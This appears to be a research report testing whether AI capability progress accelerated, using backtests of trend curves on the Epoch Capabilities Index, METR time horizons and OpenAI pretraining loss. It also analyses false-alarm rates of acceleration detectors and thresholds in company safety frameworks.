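| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

The first forecast for each measure used data up to a date between January 2024 and January 2025, so that each curve had at least four or five points. Later forecasts added newer data. Epoch AI scored each forecast on the next result and on all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand that the six-month score would be the main test.

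It also prepared four versions of the data. The first included only models that set a record on release, and the second included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available each day. The fourth joined the records with straight lines, because more frequent releases could otherwise look like faster progress.

Separate trends for reasoning models and other models forecast best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line forecast best. The broad conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data.

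To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI reranked the curves repeatedly, each time leaving out one observation or, for daily data, one block containing a tenth of the data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. In a series with fewer than 20 records, leaving out one influential AI model is enough for a curve to qualify. Several accelerating curves did well on each measure, so the study supports an acceleration much more strongly than any particular shape. The shape matters greatly for long forecasts because two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies infinite capability at a fixed date.

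The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to put on the second line. Its success therefore depends on forecasts from the 19 months before the study, which overlap heavily. The three favourable measures also overlap, because the ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath.

WeirdML V2 is an exception to the acceleration and may help explain its cause. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on working under such limits. The other explanation is that the benchmark has only a short record from before reasoning models, which could make an acceleration hard to detect.

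### Whether the faster rate lasted

Results from 2026 allow a test on data that were not available when the break was first reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 166, according to *Alexander Barry*, an Epoch AI staff page that lists the group's findings on the index. The table gives forecasts of that record from four earlier dates, using three methods. The first starts from the latest record and adds 8 points a year. The second fits one line to every record since GPT-4, and the third fits one only to records set by reasoning models.

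| Data up to the end of | Old rate of 8 a year | One line, no break | Reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 146 | 134 | – |
| December 2024 | 156 | 151 | 183 |
| August 2025 | 158 | 162 | 166 |
| December 2025 | 161 | 163 | 164 |

Forecasts that kept the old rate were too low every time. From August 2025 onwards, the line with a break was the most accurate, but by the end of that year it was only about one point better than a single line fitted to all the data. A single line becomes steeper as new records arrive, even if the forecaster never decides there was a break.

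December 2024 was the hardest date to forecast from. The line through reasoning models was fitted to only two records, both from the jump itself, so its forecast was 17 points too high. The line without a break was 15 points too low. A forecaster who correctly recognised the break would therefore have made a slightly worse forecast than one who missed it. Eight months later, with six reasoning records, the forecast from the line through reasoning models was almost exactly right.

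These forecasts are not true real-time tests, because they use scores that Epoch AI calculated in September 2026. Its estimates also change when it adds data. For example, the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161.1 points at the start of that month to 162 points two weeks later. The differences between the last two columns after mid-2025 are therefore too small to mean much, but the misses at the old rate are large enough to be meaningful.

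In spring 2026, Todd asked whether Claude Mythos marked a second acceleration, which the same test can check. If it did, the next big releases should have moved further and further above the earlier trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points above a line fitted to reasoning models up to the end of 2025 when it came out in April, Claude Fable 5 was 1.8 above it in June, and GPT-6 Astra was 1.8 above it in September. The gap did not grow, so the industry's best score had at most a small upward shift.

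Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian method on 4 November 2026, so a later score could depart from the old trend line just because the calculation changed. The old line rises 14 points a year and reaches 168.8 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record.

The time horizon offers a weaker test. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared 2025 models with METR's curve for a seven-month doubling time. Four OpenAI and xAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early, so their horizons were about 10% to 35% longer than forecast. The forecast without a break was too low again, but not by much. But METR first published its chart in March 2025, so data from after the supposed break could already have influenced the curve.

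METR's public time-horizon chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The task suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they think it would be hard to extend. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The time horizon therefore can't show whether a four-month doubling time lasted until the end of 2026. METR now has its own index, the MCI.

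### Few records, and the effect of GPT-4

Epoch AI's September 2026 trends are based on 13 records by reasoning models and 10 by other models. One of those 10, GPT-4, set a record of 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the trend for models without reasoning from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which reduces the acceleration from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 1.3.

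Like AlphaGo Zero in the record of training compute, GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that progress seemed to stop after it. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Starting the old trend with GPT-4 makes it look too slow, because the fit includes the pause but not the leap before it. Starting with Claude 3 Opus makes it look too fast, because the fit begins just as progress resumed. Epoch AI's estimate of 8 points a year from the longer series avoids both problems but relies on the uncertain early scores. Compared with that rate, 14 points a year is an acceleration of about 75%.

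The strength of the evidence for the break also depends on the noise model. The difference between 14 and 6 points a year is about six times its standard error if the scatter around each trend is independent, but only about twice if every shock lasts, as in a random walk.

The scores fit the first model better. Among the 12 gains between successive reasoning records, large gains tended to come before or after small ones, and the correlation between consecutive gains was about −0.6. Temporary noise around a line would give −0.5, and lasting shocks would give zero. Part of this pattern comes from counting only records, since an unusually good model is hard to beat soon afterwards. The correlation is also imprecise because there are so few gains. Even so, two years of results close to one line are good evidence that luck in late 2024 did not produce the whole change.

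### Whether the scales create the acceleration

An apparent acceleration in AI capability could come from the measurement scale instead of the models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this for the time horizon. The standard calculation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

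This could easily distort the apparent speed of progress while models pass through the flat region. But Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential growth, also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published ones. The usual chart is therefore a reasonable picture of ability on METR's tasks, though its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable.

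The human timings are another possible source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adjusts for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the expert guesses. Counting failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

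The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Errors could create a false bend only if they differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled engineers, their faster times would make long tasks look shorter and understate recent progress.

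The ECI has no outside unit such as human time, so its scale depends on the equation and the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. They also use average scores instead of answers to individual questions. If a developer trains its models for the kinds of test in the index, the index can rise faster than ability on other work.

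No check on METR's tasks can rule that out for both measures at once. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon therefore makes a calculation error less likely, but it provides little evidence about tasks that neither measure includes.

### One gain from reinforcement learning, or several

The new trend might also result from a single discovery. Developers learned to train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning, and the gains from this may eventually run out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates the size of these gains with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149 despite roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training).

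A one-off jump can't by itself explain the gains since 2024. If the first reasoning models had added 4.7 points and progress had then continued at 6.4 points a year, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 150, or 16 points below the actual score. But a discovery can speed up progress for several years before its effect runs out, as happened when new machines made DNA sequencing cheaper.

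nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, offered a more specific version of this argument in late 2026. The 2024 break was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company may have sped up once, at different times, for the same reason.

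The scores in Epoch AI's September data allow a rough check. The rates below compare each company's best model at the start and end of a period.

| Company | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | December 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

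This pattern supports nostalgebraist's claim about the timing. OpenAI's change looks much larger than a doubling because its first period starts with GPT-4. Anthropic's last rate depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. If the period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate falls from 22 points a year to 16.

A competing explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI has begun to speed up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal data. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence.

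Outsiders can't easily judge that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark scores alone can't separate the two explanations, since both predict a steeper slope at Anthropic from late 2025. But a delayed gain from reinforcement learning should bring Anthropic to a new steady rate of improvement, as it did OpenAI, while growing help from AI should keep raising the rate.

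### Evidence mainly from coding and mathematics

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and developers have deliberately worked on both. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with no simple check.

Even within coding, test results can overstate what a model has achieved. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which software project maintainers reviewed recent AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. The study doesn't show whether the share of acceptable solutions has grown faster since 2024.

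This objection applies less to the ECI, which covers more fields than the other measures. Ho and colleagues included tests of common sense, general knowledge and images, but they acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number can also hide large differences between fields. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index and Epoch AI's mathematics index but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. An acceleration in the ECI is therefore an acceleration in an average of the available tests. Epoch AI says it wants to add benchmarks from other fields, but few such benchmarks cover enough generations of models.

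### The faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is much newer and apparently much larger. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. For a test text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it)

A model scores lower when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that AI companies should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress in prediction central to progress in AI and equivalent to progress in compressing data.

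In the fit by Cotra and Denain described in the first section, the score fell seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. If the scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year after it. Past experience with scaling suggests a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in computing power usually reduces loss by less than the previous one.

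Measurement noise is an unlikely explanation. A large, fixed set of text gives a precise score, and a sevenfold change is far bigger than the twofold changes that are hard to distinguish from noise in the ECI. But we can't infer from precise scores whether the improvement will continue. A new training method lowers the loss of every model that uses it, so its effect lasts, like a step in a random walk. Two or three such advances close together would look like a change in slope.

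The 13 models may also represent fewer than 13 independent results. gw dates the bend to a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, and thinks several later models may share one pretraining run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If there have been only two or three runs since February, a line fits them almost automatically and gives little information about the next run.

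The factor of seven also depends on how slow the earlier period was. If OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, as gw suspects, the earlier slope was unusually low. Since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen by roughly 0.045 a year on average, and recent progress is three to four times as fast as that. This is still a large acceleration, but it could end once OpenAI has caught up.

After stalling in the 2000s, solar module prices fell quickly for about four years and ended well below the old trend. A recovery from a delay can therefore last for years and more than make up for the delay. Most of the accelerations counted earlier lasted four to seven years, but that count excludes very short ones, which matter when judging a break only nine months old.

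Capability measures so far don't show a matching break. If the ECI had started to rise twice as fast in February 2026, its trend would have reached about 174 by mid-September. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, in line with the existing trend, and the upper end of the 90% prediction interval was about 171. This is reasonable evidence that the pace hadn't doubled by then, though models take months to go from pretraining to release, so some of the improvement may not have reached the index.

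Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis for why loss breaks its trend while the ECI and METR's own MCI don't. Models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. A reasoning model can work through a problem over thousands of tokens, but loss measures only how well it predicts the next one. METR published the hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

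Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, capability rose sharply with almost no change in loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't measure what later training adds. The faster fall in loss is therefore a reason to expect more capable models only if later training continues to add as much as before.

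The forecasts for OpenAI's loss already differ widely. By November 2027 it would fall by another 0.156 at the recent rate, by about 0.045 at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and by 0.022 at the rate before February 2026. The forecasts of the ECI from December 2024 also had only a few results after the break to draw on, and both the forecast that used the new slope and the one that did not had large errors.

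## What these error rates mean for watching AI progress

If real accelerations are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, because it has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to detect a real acceleration.

### How many alarms are true

Let p be the chance that a real acceleration begins in a given year, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. If an analyst runs one check a year, the share of alarms that are true is

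ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

If a real acceleration begins in 10% of years (p) and the detector flags 90% of those (h), then in 1,000 hypothetical years it would flag 90 of 100 real accelerations. In the other 900 years, it would raise 342 false alarms at a false-alarm rate of 38%, the average in the simulations by Ho and colleagues. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be true.

Only the 38% was measured, and it comes from synthetic data. Ho and colleagues published detection times but no hit rate, so the 90% is an assumption. The 10% is also an assumption. Using 38% as the rate for one yearly check is another, because their observation windows varied in length.

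The table shows the share of alarms that are true for other values, still assuming a hit rate of 90%. The false-alarm rates of 14% and 54% are the lowest and highest from the simulations.

| Assumed yearly chance of an acceleration | 54% false alarms | 38% | 14% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 12% | 42% |
| 10% | 16% | 21% | 42% | 80% |
| 20% | 29% | 37% | 62% | 90% |

The 2% row would fit a technology whose pace rises or falls by half once every 25 years, with rises and falls equally common. The technology backtests could not rule out breaks that frequent. The 20% row comes from counting one acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index in about five years, which is very little to base a rate on. At the middle value of 10%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 2.5% for four in five alarms to be true.

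Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% only increases the share of alarms that are true from 21% to 23%, because the false alarms remain. An alarm multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by h/f, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is only 2.4 here. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance of an acceleration falls from 10% to under 2%, so the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence than an alarm. That result depends on the assumed hit rate; at 60%, the chance would fall only to about 7%.

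For many decisions, an acceleration has to last as well as be real. Five of the seven accelerations in the earlier tally lasted at least five years, though that tally is only illustrative. If 70% of real accelerations last at least five years, and the detector catches short and long ones equally often, the chance that an alarm marks a lasting acceleration is 15% with a 38% false-alarm rate, 29% with a 14% rate and 56% with a 2.5% rate. If only half last that long, the chances fall to 10%, 21% and 40%.

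### Repeated checks

Few people who follow AI check only once a year. If checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks would be

1 − (1 − f)^k

Four checks a year at a 14% false-alarm rate would give a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 38% rate would increase that chance to 85%. Even at a 2.5% rate, monthly checks would raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of years without an acceleration.

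These figures are too high because real checks overlap. A monthly check on the last two years of data reuses 23 of the 24 months, and one unusually good model can set off several alarms in a row. If an analyst tests whether an average differs from a fixed value at a 5% significance level, and repeats the test ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. If the analyst never stopped testing, a false alarm would eventually be certain. To keep the total chance at 5% over ten checks, the analyst would have to use a significance level of about 1% for each. Ho and colleagues suggest that sequential testing, which makes this kind of adjustment, might improve their detector.

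Overlap also makes repeated alarms weaker evidence than they seem. Four independent alarms from a detector with a 38% false-alarm rate would raise the chance of an acceleration from 10% to 78%, but when the four come in consecutive months, the later ones may add little to the first. Alarms on different indexes have the same problem if the indexes share models and benchmarks.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

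In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a test for whether AI progress is accelerating, in the system card (safety documentation) for Claude Mythos Preview. The test uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with Epoch AI's data on other companies' models. Anthropic fits one line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this calculation with the break placed at each of the three models before the newest.

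The result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the slopes in index points a year.

| Break placed at | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break hardly changes the earlier slope, but the later slope more than doubles when the final segment covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Over those two months, the slope depends heavily on one new score.

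A slope measured over two months is very imprecise. Anthropic's 95% intervals for three models reported in September were about ten points wide, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.5 points for each score. If the errors were independent, the slope between two such scores two months apart would have a standard error of about 21 points a year, more than the entire earlier slope. Neighbouring models probably share some errors, which would make the slope more precise. But Anthropic calculated the intervals by refitting the index to random selections of 80% of the benchmarks, which, for a simple average, understates the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks by about half.

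Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This is a good way to measure false alarms, but Anthropic did not publish a count.

Results from later models suggested that the April alarm had detected a level shift. In June, METR (2026) found that its tests of Claude Mythos 5 were consistent with progress roughly on trend. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the April jump as a one-time event that raised the whole trend line without permanently speeding up progress.

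Extending the steepest slope from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 gives a gain of 27 points. The other later slopes give about 12, and the earlier slope gives about six. The published scores were about 161 in April and 162 in September, but Anthropic refitted the index in between, so the true gain is uncertain. METR later estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That period includes the April jump, which may account for part of the estimated speedup.

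### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model triggers stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares three that concern faster AI progress.

| Framework | Pace that crosses the threshold | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate expected without major AI help | Automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling |
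| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster than in the past | Developers used the model to speed up their work |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The model caused the improvement |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company has since revised its threshold. By September, a model crossed it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerated dramatically for reasons likely related to automated research. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged in August that progress was not twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up, but was less confident of this than it had been previously.

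*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common rule, under which a model crosses the threshold if it causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This gives the same extra progress as doubling the rate for a year. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months of normal progress, and a year at twice the rate produces 24, so each adds 12 months of progress. The comparison assumes that both thresholds use the same normal rate and that OpenAI's "several months" means three.

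To apply the rule, an analyst calculates

r = (new score − old score) / (new date − old date)

using two of a company's record-setting models released at least three months apart. The threshold requires r to be at least five times the baseline rate r₀. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4, so the ratio was 2.66. Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of about 30 points to cross the threshold.

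### What past volatility implies for a three-month test

Doubling the rate for a year and multiplying it by five for three months add the same progress, but chance is less likely to produce the shorter, faster burst. If yearly shocks are independent and lasting, the measured ratio over T years has a standard deviation of

K / (μ√T)

where μ is the size of the normal yearly change and K is the volatility. The table uses the volatilities that Farmer and Lafond measured. It shows how often chance alone would cross each threshold, assuming that the analyst knows the normal rate exactly.

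| Technology | Twice the rate over 3 months | Twice the rate over a year | Five times the rate over 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| DRAM | 28% | 12% | 1% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 25% | 9% |

A three-month test therefore needs a high threshold, which misses most real accelerations. If AI progress were as volatile as transistor progress, a true tripling of the rate would cross the fivefold threshold in only about 2% of three-month periods, and a true fivefold increase would cross it in half of them. AI's volatility is hard to estimate from so few record-setting models, and errors in measuring capability would add to that volatility.

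Dated scores from Ho and colleagues allow a rough backtest on OpenAI's models. The baseline is their estimate of the trend before April 2024, which is 0.352 units a year.

| Models compared | Months apart | Rate as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 14 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o and o1-mini | 4 | 3.3 |
| o1-mini and o1 | 3 | 1.3 |
| o1 and o3 | 4 | 2.0 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 4 | 1.3 |

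The fivefold rule would have raised no alarm, even when the first reasoning models arrived. A twofold rule would have flagged their arrival, but the measured rate was faster than the later pace. This backtest, like the earlier ones of the ECI, uses scores calculated afterwards.

The test also reacts late. A company could delay a release to lengthen the interval between models, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends using the date a model became available internally, if outsiders can learn it. A new model's score gain comes from work done before that model could help with research, so progress may already be faster by the time the score appears.

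### Fixed and moving baselines

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends a fixed baseline, which makes a large difference if progress speeds up gradually. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every two years. Each year's pace is then about 1.4 times the previous year's, so an analyst who always uses the previous year as the baseline would never see it double, even though progress would be eight times as fast after six years. Measured against a fixed baseline from the start, the pace would cross the twofold threshold after two years and the fivefold threshold after about four years and eight months.

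The choice of baseline period still matters. The paper considers 2018–2024 and 2024 alone, and notes that the later period gives a higher baseline if progress had already sped up. On the public ECI, five times the baseline is 40 points a year using the old rate of 8, but 70 using the newer rate of 14.

With a fixed baseline, an analyst can also keep counting an old acceleration. The current rate of 14 is already 1.75 times the baseline of 8, so a further rise of about 14% would reach a twofold threshold. Reporting two ratios addresses this. The ratio to the fixed period shows the total change in pace, and the ratio to the recent trend shows whether the pace has changed again.

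Anthropic's April method used a partly moving baseline because it always tested for breaks at the latest few models. Anthropic's September chart instead kept the line fitted to models before Mythos Preview. Each new version of the index slightly changes old scores, so the analyst should recalculate the fixed period's slope using the same version as the new score.

### Matching the response to its cost

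How strong the evidence should be depends on what someone plans to do with it. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm and B the net benefit of responding to a true one. Responding is worthwhile on average if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds

C / (B + C)

The next table uses invented ratios of benefit to cost. The last column again assumes a 10% yearly chance of an acceleration and a 90% hit rate.

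| Response | Assumed B ÷ C | Chance needed | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test and request more data | 20 | 5% | Any |
| Commission an outside review | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| Delay a release | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Pause development | 0.25 | 80% | 2.5% |

The least burdensome response is worthwhile even without an alarm, because the assumed chance of an acceleration is already above 5%. An alarm from a detector with a 38% false-alarm rate justifies an outside review, but not a delayed release. People who disagree about the dangers of faster AI progress will choose different ratios of benefit to harm. Someone who thinks a timely pause would do 20 times as much good as an unnecessary one would do harm should pause at a 5% chance of an acceleration.

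### Evidence on causes

Evidence about causes can help people decide whether to do more than investigate. To raise the chance that an acceleration is real from 21% to 80%, the evidence would have to be about 15 times as likely with a real acceleration as with a false alarm. It can also help separate AI's contribution from other causes. For example, if training compute broke its trend at the same time, the extra compute is a likely explanation.

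After the April alarm, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it had identified and concluded that AI had contributed little to those advances. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. When staff followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than first claimed.

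Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, whose average estimate was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times that uplift. Under the simplifying assumption that the pace of progress rises with productivity raised to a fixed power, a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by about 30%. Todd used researcher Ryan Greenblatt's lower productivity estimate of 1.6 times and calculated that it would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

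Surveys are weak evidence on this question. METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It recommended larger samples and more early-warning indicators. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

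Measures of code output are more objective, but the amount of code can grow much faster than research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Lines merged per engineer were steady from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. These figures show that AI changed how Anthropic writes software.

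*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that the cause of faster AI progress may matter less for some decisions, because faster progress increases other risks whatever is driving it. This is a good reason to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, for example, before anyone knows the cause, but a weaker reason for measures that only make sense if AI is speeding up its own development.

### Acting on weak alarms

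The case for acting early is strongest when delay does the most harm. Under the fivefold rule, AI developers make at least 15 months' worth of normal progress before the threshold can be crossed. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal indicators lag and could miss a very recent acceleration. Some responses also take time to prepare. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but the barriers to controlling the technology are extraordinary. Anyone who wants a slowdown to be possible later therefore has a reason to start preparing while the evidence is still weak.

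One argument against pausing at every alarm is that, at the assumed rates, a detector with a 38% false-alarm rate produces nearly four false alarms for every true one. A company that paused each time would lose ground to competitors that didn't, and its later warnings might carry less weight.

Waiting can also improve the evidence quickly. In the earlier calculation with an alarm threshold of 1.5 and an assumed 10% yearly chance of an acceleration, one more month of data would raise the share of alarms that are true from 41% to 81%. The gain would be smaller if shocks were lasting or the break date were unknown, so waiting would be harder to justify.

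An inquiry can start while data are still coming in. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 using limited access and some information from Anthropic. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Before the model's release in November, METR completed its broader assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, using much more internal information.
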